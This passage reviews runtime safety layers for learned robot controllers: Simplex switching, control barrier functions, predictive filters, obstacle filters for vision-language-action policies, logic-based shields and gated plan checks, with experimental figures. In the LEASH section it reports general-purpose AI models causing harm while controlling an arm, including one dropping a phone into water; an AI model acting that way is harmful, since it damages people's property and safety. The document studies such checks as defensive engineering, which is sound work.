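- The model covers the way the robot really moves. A wet floor or a heavy load lengthens the braking distance, and so can damage. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, in *RSimplex*, warn that a physical failure can change a machine so much that its original Simplex design no longer works.
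- The robot knows its own state and where the obstacles are and will be. Jung and colleagues assume that obstacles stay still. If a person were walking towards the base in the example at 1.6 metres per second, they would cover 0.96 metres in the 0.6 seconds before it stopped, and the switching distance would grow from 0.40 to 1.36 metres.
- The check finishes on time. Black-Box Simplex treats a late check as a failed one, so the robot follows its stored plan.
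- The policy has no other route to the motors.
- The state in which the backup leaves the robot remains safe.

Many policies build their chunks from random noise, so a developer might let the policy try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, point out that repeated tries make the check more likely to accept a dangerous command. If the check wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous commands, its errors are independent and every proposal is dangerous, the chance of accepting one rises to 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty.

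Their solution is to work out the whole set of permitted commands before looking at any proposal. The braking rule effectively does this because it judges every command by the same distance estimate. As long as the model is right, a dangerous command can get through only if that estimate is wrong, and proposing more commands doesn't make the estimate more likely to be wrong. This gives a deterministic check an advantage over one that runs a new statistical test on each command.

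Wan and colleagues bound the total risk by summing the chance of an error in each decision, then adding the chance that the backup's own safety proof fails. With ten decisions a second and a one-in-a-million chance of error in each, decision errors alone bring the bound to 3.6% after an hour. The true risk may be much lower, but the bound shows how accurate the state estimate has to be.

If all the conditions hold, the bound is the same for every policy. A manufacturer could then release a new policy without repeating the safety analysis, which would be useful for home robots that receive frequent updates.

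### A test on a delivery robot

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested how well such a proof holds on a real robot. Their wheeled parcel robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. Its backup controller was a standard rule that steers towards a point further along the path. The rule had two settings, one that could recover from more states and one that drove faster. For each setting, a laptop took about 100 minutes to calculate the states from which the rule could bring the robot back.

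In simulation, Jäger and colleagues produced dangerous commands by reversing the steering. When the simulation used the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. They then injected faults on the real robot as it drove in circles of three sizes, using either setting or both.

| Look-ahead | Takeovers | Safety violations | Largest distance from path |
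|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the backup needed far more warning than the proof implied. Computing time wasn't the problem, since a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst.

Finally, the robot drove an urban test track under a neural network that had learned from human driving. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the backup took control three times in three runs, not counting activations at the start and end of the track. No takeover lasted longer than 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. This is encouraging, but three runs are very few. Jäger and colleagues also found the look-ahead by trial and error, so the original proof doesn't cover it.

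A long look-ahead also has the drawback of handing over control earlier. With a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds instead of 0.1, the base in the braking example would have to hand over 1.05 metres from the cupboard. In a small kitchen, the backup would be in control much of the time.

### Giving control back

In the original Simplex, the backup kept control until a person re-enabled the main controller. This rule is sensible in a laboratory, but owners would soon switch off a home robot that needed their help after every near-collision with a chair.

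Newer versions return control to the learned policy automatically. Designers make the threshold for handing back control stricter than the one for taking over, because the two controllers could alternate rapidly if the thresholds were the same. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, used this approach on a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. At that speed, the backup took over if the next step would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The policy regained control only once the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

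Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the backup drives. The network keeps producing commands, and a simulation works out what each would have done if the rover had carried it out. The training penalises any command that would have triggered a takeover. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs among 12 fixed obstacles. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without its safety layer from 1,000 starting points. Retraining cut the number of runs with a command that would have needed a takeover from 100 to 8, and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so a home with shifting clutter would be a harder test.

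Barrier-based Simplex simplifies the decision itself. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, developed an early version, and Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, derive the switching rule automatically. They start from a barrier certificate, a function h that is negative in every unsafe state and proves that the backup can keep the system safe wherever h is positive. For the braking example, a suitable function is:

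h = distance − v²/2a − 0.05

At 0.40 metres and 1.0 metre per second, h is 0.10. If the base holds its speed, h falls by 1.0 per second and reaches zero at the end of the cycle, so the backup takes over. For more complicated systems, Damare and colleagues predict h from its rates of change and subtract the largest possible prediction error. In a simulated power network with a controller that kept raising the voltage, the rule switched to the backup about three steps before a violation would have occurred. The rule was therefore not very cautious, although a power network is much easier to model than a cluttered worktop.

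A barrier certificate requires a proof about the backup before the robot moves. Black-Box Simplex needs no such proof because it checks each plan at run time, and even a faulty backup can't cause harm if the checks are correct. Mehmood and colleagues simulated 12 robots crossing a circle at once, with controllers that could produce unsafe plans. The decision module rejected plans ten times, and all the robots arrived without colliding. For home robots, a barrier certificate seems well suited to braking a wheeled base. Black-Box Simplex is more promising for an arm in clutter, where a backup is hard to verify in advance, if the robot can simulate its motion quickly and accurately.

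### What can take over in a home

All these designs need a backup that works. The best-known success is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which follows the same pattern with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness and the aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It always uses this manoeuvre, which works because the sky above an aircraft is usually empty, whereas no direction in a home is so reliably clear.

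Stopping is often the only candidate for a backup behavior. Engineers can verify it easily, and a wheeled base can stay stopped indefinitely on a flat floor. Stopping can't rule out contact, since a child may run into a stationary robot. At most, it ensures that the robot isn't moving when that happens. Stopping can also be dangerous in some situations.

A somewhat more useful backup gets the robot moving again. The backup in Phan and colleagues' rover stops, picks a clear direction at random, turns and drives away slowly enough to stop again. An arm could retrace its last few movements, because that space was empty moments ago, but it would have to check that nobody had reached in since. Putting down a full pan is much harder because the robot has to find a free, level, heatproof surface. A controller that can do that reliably is almost as complex as the policy it backs up.

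A robot can also have several backups. Jäger and colleagues' decision module lets the policy continue if any one of them could still recover the robot. A home robot might retreat if the way back is clear and stop otherwise, which would let the policy work closer to obstacles than either backup would alone. However, in their tests, all three violations at the 0.50-second look-ahead happened with both backup settings in use.

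Recovery can also be learned. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) trains a network to score how likely a policy is to succeed from a given state and uses the score to guide a Franka arm back to familiar situations. This could save many tasks that a stop would end, but because the score comes from a network, the method can't serve as the verified core of a Simplex design. A robot could try learned recovery first and use a plain stop as the fallback.

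*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex, with a verified safe controller, as the runtime layer for machines controlled by large learned models. That controller is the hardest part to provide for household manipulation. *PIER* (2026), which checks camera evidence before a robot arm may begin each stage of a task, has no verified backup controller and does not claim the guarantees of runtime assurance.

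## Correcting each command as little as possible

When a backup controller takes over, the policy loses control of the whole robot, even if only a small part of its command was dangerous. Other safety filters change the command as little as possible by calculating the closest permitted command at every control step.

### A speed limit that tightens near the edge

The usual tool is the control barrier function. An engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. If a robot must stay half a metre from people, h can be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres. The filter then enforces one condition:

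dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all at the edge of the safe set. A robot that always meets the condition keeps h at or above h(0) × e^(−αt), where h(0) is the starting value. This bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays there. If something pushes the robot outside the set, h becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, which moves the robot back toward it.

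Earlier barrier methods didn't let h fall anywhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed that rule because it was needlessly strict well inside the safe set. They also showed how to choose the command by solving a small optimisation problem. In its simplest form, the filter looks for the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

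For most robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command. The problem is then a quadratic program, a standard type that a computer can often solve in a few milliseconds or less. If the policy's command already meets the condition, the solution is that same command. Engineers can add conditions for other obstacles and for motor limits.

Suppose the policy commands a gripper to move forwards at 0.3 metres per second and sideways at 0.4, with a vase straight ahead. If h is 0.05 metres and α is 2 per second, the gripper may approach the vase at no more than 0.1 metres per second. The program cuts the forward speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.4, so the gripper starts to slide past the vase. If the policy had steered straight at the vase, the gripper would have slowed almost to a halt in front of it, because the program corrects commands but doesn't plan a path around the vase.

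### Approaching a person

Suppose h = distance − 0.5 metres, α = 2 per second, and the policy commands a wheeled robot to drive towards a person at 1.0 metre per second.

- At 0.8 metres from someone standing still, h is 0.3 and may fall by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. The filter cuts the robot's speed to 0.6.
- If the person walks towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, their walking uses up most of that allowance, and the robot may approach at only 0.1.
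- At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 and may fall by 0.4 metres per second. The person is still approaching at 0.5, so the robot must back away at 0.1.

The second and third results depend on knowing how fast the person is moving. If the filter used only the person's position, it would still allow 0.6 metres per second at 0.8 metres, six times the correct limit.

A person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards the robot from 0.8 metres away would force it to reverse at 1.0 metre per second. If its motors can't do that, the program has no solution. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this conflict for simple systems.

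The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With a stationary person, it starts to slow the robot at 1.5 metres when α = 1, at 1.0 metre when α = 2 and at 0.7 metres when α = 5. A robot that follows the limit exactly decelerates at α times its speed, so at 1.0 metre per second these settings require braking of 1, 2 and 5 metres per second squared. A high α therefore lets the robot work closer to people but requires stronger brakes.

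*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) argues that researchers often don't check whether the robot, with its real motors, can meet the condition everywhere in the claimed safe set. Until someone has shown this, Kim calls a function such as distance − 0.5 only a candidate. This candidate works if the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly, but not if the robot has momentum, because a robot that is exactly 0.5 metres away and still rolling forwards will get closer than 0.5 metres however hard it brakes. The function then has to include the braking distance v²/2a, as the barrier certificate for the wheeled base did.

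### Planning several steps ahead

Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated robot can be very hard. A predictive safety filter avoids much of this work by making a short plan at every step. In the version that Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, introduced, the filter looks for a sequence of N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that

minimises ‖u₀ − u_policy‖, subject to every predicted state and command staying within its limits, and the last state lying in a known safe set

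The robot carries out u₀ and then plans again, so it never has to follow a plan to the end. The previous plan serves as a fallback, as in Black-Box Simplex. A predictive filter looks for the acceptable command closest to the policy's, whereas Black-Box Simplex accepts or rejects the policy's command as a whole.

A filter that plans ahead can intervene later. If the robot approaching a stationary person at 1.0 metre per second had the same brakes and cycle time as the base that drove towards the cupboard, it would need 0.35 metres to stop. A predictive filter could therefore leave its command unchanged until it was 0.85 metres away, whereas the barrier filter with α = 2 starts to slow it at 1.0 metre.

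*Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, compares several designs on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor must keep within 0.3 radians of upright. For six seconds, the main controller commands full torque, first one way and then the other.

- A filter that switched to a backup controller at the edge of the safe set kept the pendulum safe, but its commands jumped rapidly back and forth.
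- A barrier function gave smooth commands but confined the pendulum to a smaller safe set than the best method could find.
- A predictive filter that planned 20 steps ahead was smooth and changed the commands least of the practical designs, but needed several orders of magnitude more computation. With only two steps, it changed them the most.

They also calculated what an ideal filter would do if given every future command in advance. It intervened for about two seconds at the start and then let the remaining commands through. A policy that outputs action chunks provides its commands up to about a second ahead, which ordinary controllers don't do. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues note that a predictive filter can include known future commands in its calculation, which seems a promising use of chunks.

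Barrier filters act smoothly because they intervene early. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn some precomputed safe sets into barrier functions, so that engineers can tune how early the filter acts instead of having it wait until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set.

A predictive filter also depends heavily on its model of the robot. Wabersich and Zeilinger's original design surrounds the predicted path with a tube that widens at each step to allow for errors, and keeps the whole tube within the limits. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) warns that even minor deviations from the model can make such a filter fail. It adds a second planning problem that always has a solution and leads the robot back to states where the original filter works.

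### From an instruction to a forbidden region

A barrier function needs positions and shapes, but a VLA gets only images and an instruction. The filter must also know which objects the robot is supposed to touch. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, describe AEGIS, which they present as the first system to add control barrier functions to VLAs. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
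2. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds that object in the image and draws a box around it.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the object into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the fifth of the points farthest from the centre, then keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
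5. At every control step, 20 times a second, a quadratic program changes the policy's command just enough to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

AEGIS measures the gap by placing a plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and taking h as the distance from that plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If h is positive, the plane lies between the two ellipsoids. The program can tilt the plane as the arm moves, which keeps h from underestimating the gap too much.

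Hu and colleagues set α to 10. At 20 steps a second, this lets the gripper close up to half of the remaining gap in each step, so the filter intervenes late. With 5 centimetres left, it still allows an approach at 0.5 metres per second. Solving the program takes 0.356 milliseconds, about 1/47 of the time the policy needs.

They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built by adding obstacles to an existing set of simulated tasks for a Franka arm. Each of the 16 tasks has one scenario where the obstacle is near the target object and one where it blocks the arm's path. They ran each scenario 50 times, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The policy was π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence.

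On its own, π0.5 avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes. With AEGIS it avoided them in 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%. The filter can improve task success because an obstacle the arm knocks over may hide the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues also tried the filter on a real Franka arm but give no counts.

Their figures don't show how often the robot finished a task without a collision, a measure called safe success. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, re-ran the benchmark with a different vision-language model and got a similar collision-free rate for AEGIS, 69.3%. Safe success rose greatly, from 15.1% to 49.8%, but in about half of the episodes the robot still hit the obstacle or failed at its task.

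Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions mainly on perception. The vision-language model may name the wrong object, the detector may misplace it, or step 3 may remove part of it. The filter also keeps only the gripper from hitting things, so the forearm can still knock a glass off the table.

### Guarding the forearm and following a moving hazard

Agarwal extended AEGIS to cover more of the arm and to track moving objects. Five ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm, with three overlapping along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the same quadratic program. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded.

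The policy commands the gripper's motion, so the program has to estimate how the wrist and forearm will move. An arm with seven joints can move its gripper along the same path with the elbow in different positions. The program assumes the arm will make the smallest joint movement that produces the commanded gripper motion, but the arm's controller may use a different one.

The system identifies the hazard and fits its ellipsoid once, at the start. It then uses optical flow to track a grid of points on the object from one camera image to the next. Every five control steps, or 0.25 seconds, it shifts the ellipsoid by the median movement of those points. The ellipsoid's shape and orientation stay fixed, so the method assumes the object slides without turning much or changing height. If the tracking looks unreliable, the ellipsoid stays in place while the software searches for the object.

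Agarwal tested the system in six conditions. The hazard stood still in one, circled with a radius of 25 millimetres in another, and moved back and forth over 300 millimetres in a third. In the other three, it moved 50, 150 or 300 millimetres in one direction and stopped. All moving hazards travelled at 5 centimetres per second. Each system ran 624 episodes per condition, and an episode counted as a collision if the hazard ended up more than about a millimetre from where it should have been.

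| Hazard motion | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, AEGIS | Collisions, five ellipsoids | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, five ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 83.49% | 22.76% | 21.15% | 14.74% | 52.40% |
| Circle, 25 mm | 78.85% | 38.14% | 33.65% | 18.59% | 48.72% |
| Shuttle, 300 mm | 59.62% | 41.67% | 36.54% | 37.18% | 51.92% |
| One way, 50 mm | 72.76% | 42.47% | 25.32% | 23.88% | 44.07% |
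| One way, 150 mm | 53.04% | 40.22% | 24.52% | 39.58% | 49.04% |
| One way, 300 mm | 45.99% | 29.17% | 22.44% | 42.15% | 56.41% |
| Mean | 65.62% | 35.74% | 27.27% | 29.35% | 50.43% |

Without a filter, the arm hit the stationary hazard most often, probably because the other hazards sometimes moved out of the arm's way. The five-ellipsoid filter reduced collisions in every condition. Its mean collision rate was significantly lower than AEGIS's. Its mean safe success was also higher (50.43% against 44.90%), but that difference could be due to chance. Average task success barely changed, from 62.93% without the filter to 61.38% with it.

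Many of the remaining collisions were milder than the millimetre threshold suggests. If only episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard count, the rate fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. In a separate test with stationary hazards, the arm typically pushed the object 148 millimetres in a collision without a filter and 33 millimetres with the five ellipsoids.

Agarwal also compared the system with OSCBF, a filter that acts on joint torques. OSCBF collided in 48.96% of episodes on average, but its model of the robot leaves out the open fingertips. In the 300-millimetre one-way condition, OSCBF's collision rate fell from 31.73% to 25.80% when the hazard was enclosed in a sphere instead of a tighter ellipsoid. Agarwal therefore doesn't conclude that filtering torques gives less protection. The result suggests that the shapes used to model the robot and obstacle can matter as much as the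 filter.

### What each addition contributed

To find out how much the extra ellipsoids helped, Agarwal ran the 1,600 episodes with stationary hazards twice using the same perception, once guarding only the gripper and once guarding the wrist and forearm as well. The extra coverage reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%. With perfect knowledge of the hazard's shape and position, it reduced the share from 21.9% to 14.4%.

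For tracking, Agarwal used the condition in which the hazard moves 300 millimetres away. Collisions depended on how the system estimated the hazard's position:

- With the ellipsoid frozen at its starting position, 30.3% of episodes had a collision.
- Running the detector again at regular intervals gave 30.1%, almost no improvement. The software accepted new detections only near the last accepted position, so it often rejected correct ones after the object had moved.
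- Optical flow reduced the rate to 22.4%.
- With the hazard's true motion in place of optical flow, it was 20.2%. With its exact shape as well, it was 18.4%.

Optical flow therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reduction possible with perfect information. Updating the position more often than every five steps made no clear difference, but updating it only every 80 steps (four seconds) raised the rate to 30.0%. These intervals suit an object moving at 5 centimetres per second, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 40 centimetres in the usual 0.25 seconds between updates.

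The whole system ran on a laptop without a separate graphics card. The quadratic program took 2.0 milliseconds on average and 2.2 at the 99th percentile, and each optical-flow update took about 3.1 milliseconds. Naming and locating the hazard took about 1.6 seconds but happened only once per episode. Of the repeated steps, the policy was by far the slowest, at 343 milliseconds per call. Agarwal reduced this to 177 milliseconds by removing unused inputs and halving the number of steps the policy takes to refine each chunk. In the 300-millimetre condition, the faster policy left collisions almost unchanged but lowered task success by 4.2 percentage points.

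Finally, Agarwal tried the system on an SO-101, a small real arm, while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. In four tasks with four attempts each, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. The difference in contacts is encouraging, but the sample is small and the person could not repeat exactly the same movement in every episode.

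### Protecting everything except the target

AEGIS and Agarwal's filter each protect one named object. A kitchen table may hold a dozen things worth protecting, so other researchers treat everything as an obstacle except the object the robot needs.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small part of the π0.5 policy's network reliably focuses on whatever the arm is reaching for. Their filter reads this signal at every step and keeps the gripper away from everything except that object. If the signal is unclear, the filter keeps the gripper away from everything.

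They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared their filter with one that received the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of episodes without a filter, 71% with the fixed-position filter and 27% with their filter. With stationary obstacles, their filter did worse than the fixed-position filter, at 27% against 21%. Their filter took 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available.

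This design makes the safety layer depend on the policy it is meant to check. If the policy mistakes a wine glass for the cup it should fetch, the filter will probably exempt the wine glass. Naming the target separately from the instruction would avoid that failure.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also corrects each command as little as possible, and it protects the entire arm and whatever the arm is holding. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation over the grid. The solution is a smooth function that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in the free space, so it can serve as the safety function h for any number of objects of any shape. The filter checks h at hundreds of points on the arm, and adds points around an object when the gripper closes on it.

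Smaller cells are more precise but make the equation slower to solve. With 1-centimetre cells throughout a workspace 2.4 metres across, solving it took 92 milliseconds. Wilkinson and colleagues used 3-centimetre cells for most of the space and 1-centimetre cells only where the task takes place, which cut the time to under 5 milliseconds.

On SafeLIBERO, Wilkinson and colleagues' filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of episodes, compared with 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules and 23.1% for π0.5 alone. Without the points on the held object, it avoided collisions in 76.7%, so most of its advantage over AEGIS came from protecting what the gripper carries. Its safe success rate was still about the same as that of AEGIS (52.1% versus 54.4%), because the stricter filter more often prevented the arm from finishing the task. These rates aren't directly comparable with Agarwal's, since Wilkinson and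 colleagues used noise-free simulated perception and counted collisions differently.

The filter also ran on a real Franka arm, with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras around it. It corrected commands 150 times a second and recalculated h 40 times a second. In one continuous run, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and h stayed positive throughout. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't establish a failure rate, and few homes will have so many sensors around a table.

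To let the arm grasp the banana, the software clears the box around it from the map of occupied space. Anything else inside that box probably loses its protection too, such as the fingers of a child reaching for the banana.

### What the theorems cover

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not touch the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right object and the two ellipsoids completely enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Agarwal states the conditions for the five-ellipsoid filter more fully. The hazard must stay still, the system must have exact values for all positions and shapes, the arm must start in a safe state, and the program must have a solution at every moment in continuous time.

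The working system does not reliably meet any of these conditions. It estimates shapes from camera images, approximates the motion of the forearm, and holds each command for a twentieth of a second. Its constraints also leave out the hazard's speed, the term that cut the wheeled robot's limit from 0.6 to 0.1 metres per second. At each step, the program guarantees only that the command meets the constraints for the latest estimate of the hazard's position. Agarwal therefore treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result.

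Wilkinson and colleagues include the motion of obstacles in their condition, and their guarantee covers the whole arm. It still holds only if the map never underestimates an obstacle, any held object doesn't slip far, and the motors closely follow the commanded speeds. An obstacle can also move so fast that the arm can't reach the speed required.

Kim's criticism applies to the proofs for stationary obstacles. All these filters assume the arm reaches each commanded speed instantly. A command of zero would therefore stop the arm at once and keep it safe among stationary objects, so even a simple rule against entering occupied space would prevent collisions. Momentum and moving people make safety harder to prove, because the proof then requires a limit on how fast people move and an arm quick enough to respond. Kim adds that experiments can't substitute for such a proof, since a robot that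 has succeeded in a million trials may still fail in the next.

The filters also differ in what they do when the program has no solution, meaning that no command meets a filter's constraints. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's logs the event and sends the arm the policy's original command uncorrected.

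## Fixed rules on tasks and plans

A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still ruin something. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put general-purpose AI models in control of an arm, and Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. Preventing semantic harm like this requires a rule about phones and water, applied to the robot's task or plan before the robot carries it out.

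There is also more time to check rules at this level than to run a motion filter, because a planner may issue only about ten steps over several minutes.

### A shield for the stove

The most rigorous design is a shield, a safety filter computed from logical rules over discrete states and actions. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018, and *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys later methods. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a model of everything relevant that the robot and its surroundings can do, and software computes which actions to allow in each state.

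Suppose the rule is "never leave the stove on while out of the kitchen". Engineers write such rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step from now on", so the rule becomes:

G (stove on → robot in kitchen)

The software turns this formula into an automaton, a machine that takes in the state of the world at each step and moves to an error state as soon as the rule is broken. Checking this rule requires no memory of earlier steps, so the automaton has only two states, "kept" and "broken".

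Suppose the home has a kitchen and a hall, and the robot can turn the stove's knob only from the kitchen. The software treats the problem as a game in which the robot picks an action each turn and the environment picks a response, such as a person turning the knob. The robot loses if the automaton reaches its error state.

To solve the game, the software starts with W₀, the set of all states that don't break the rule, and repeatedly shrinks it:

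W_{k+1} = the states in W_k where some action keeps the robot in W_k, whatever the environment does

Each removal can trap further states, so the software repeats this until nothing changes. The final set W plays the same part as the safe set in a motion filter. In each state, the shield allows every action that keeps the robot in W against all possible responses, and blocks the rest. For the stove, it allows these actions:

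| Situation | Nobody else uses the stove | Someone may turn it on at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in kitchen, stove off | Wait, turn it on, or leave | Wait or turn it on |
| Robot in kitchen, stove on | Wait or turn it off | Wait or turn it off |
| Robot in hall, stove off | Wait or go to the kitchen | Go to the kitchen |
| Robot in hall, stove on | Rule already broken | Rule already broken |

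If nobody else uses the stove, the shield only stops the robot from leaving the kitchen while the stove is on. But when other people use it too, someone could turn it on just as the robot leaves, so the shield can follow the rule only by never letting the robot leave. This makes the rule useless in a shared home.

The engineer could relax it to "never be out of the kitchen with the stove on for two steps in a row". The automaton must now keep track of the previous step. Suppose there is also a bedroom on the far side of the hall. If someone turns on the stove while the robot is in the hall, the robot can be back in the kitchen one step later. From the bedroom it needs two steps, which would break the rule. The shield therefore allows the hall and blocks the bedroom, even though bedrooms aren't in the rule and entering one doesn't itself break it. The relaxed rule also lets the robot leave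 the kitchen while the stove is on, as long as it returns on the next step, which the engineer may not have intended.

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two ways to connect a shield to a policy. A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions before it chooses. They also describe probabilistic shields for cases where nobody can guarantee safety, such as when a knob sometimes sticks. These shields calculate how likely the rule is to hold after each action and block any action for which that probability is too low.

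The main practical limit is the number of states, which doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so a home with 10 rooms and 20 such facts has more than 10 million. One remedy is to analyse only the next few steps while the robot carries out the current one. Könighofer and colleagues caution that this analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits systems that can wait for an answer. A household planner can usually wait between steps, unlike an arm that is already moving.

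### Checking a plan before it runs

A language model writes plans in sentences, and a checker needs symbols. Developers can bridge the gap by making the model choose from a fixed list of actions, as Pixel's planner does, and by writing down what each action changes. Suppose someone in the bedroom asks for a boiled egg and the model returns this plan:

1. Put the egg in a pan of water on the stove.
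2. Turn on the stove.
3. Wait ten minutes.
4. Take the egg to the bedroom.
5. Return to the kitchen.
6. Turn off the stove.

The checker goes through the plan and updates its facts after each step. Step 2 makes "stove on" true and step 4 makes "robot in kitchen" false, so step 4 breaks the original rule. Deleting step 4 would satisfy the rule but leave the person without an egg. A better repair moves step 6 ahead of step 4. The checker can also return the rejected step to the language model with the reason and prompt it for a new plan.

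The checker has to recheck the whole plan after any repair, because an edit can create a new hazard. For example, if the robot can't reach the tap and the checker deletes the step that fills a pan, the robot will heat an empty pan when it follows the rest of the plan.

Many household rules concern the order of actions, which temporal logic expresses well. IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios, checks whether a model takes each precaution at the right point in the task. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the models in the 2025 IS-Bench study did poorly. Prompting them to reason about safety made their plans safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

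A checker can use a fact only if something measures it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) applies temporal-logic rules to recordings of simulated robots, and scores a rule only where the simulator provides the necessary quantities. Many kitchen rules would concern closeness to people, heat damage or real spills, which need extra signals. In a real kitchen, a stove that sends its setting over the home network would give a checker much more reliable input than a camera pointed at the knob.

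### Plan checks on a real arm

Zhu and colleagues built a system that checks plans on a physical robot. It works with general-purpose models that control the arm step by step, and it has three checkpoints, which they call gates:

1. The task gate judges the user's instruction together with the current camera images. If it rejects the instruction, the task ends.
2. The action gate judges each action that the planner proposes. If it rejects one, the planner must propose another.
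3. The commit gate acts during long skills. Fixed code pauses the arm whenever it is about to open its gripper or pour, and the gate judges that operation against fresh images.

The third gate covers changes that happen after the robot starts a skill. In one test task, the robot has to put a dumbbell in a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket while the arm is lifting.

The system is only partly deterministic. At each gate, a learned model called Jev outputs a safety score between 0 and 1, and fixed code allows the action only if the score is above a threshold. Jev is fast because it outputs a number in response to a set question instead of writing text. A general-purpose model, GPT-6 Luna, took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks. The planner and the gates all receive the same written safety policy.

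The test set has 92 simulated tasks and 13 for a real Dobot arm with a two-finger gripper. In one task, the robot must move a cup to a coaster, and a laptop lies between them. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated, and the user then asks it to put the pan in their hands. Harm includes potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. For harmful requests, stopping in time counts as a safe success. Each figure for the simulated tasks covers 276 runs, and each model had one run on each real task.

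| Model controlling the arm | Harm, simulation | Safe success, simulation | Harmful runs, real arm (of 13) | Safe successes, real arm (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% → 0.00% | 78.99% → 80.80% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
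| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

The arrows point from results without the system to results with it. Harm fell and safe success rose for every model, which is unusual because the motion filters often reduce collisions without increasing the number of tasks completed. For the two strongest OpenAI models in simulation, the checks added only 1.66% to the average running time and about half a cent per run.

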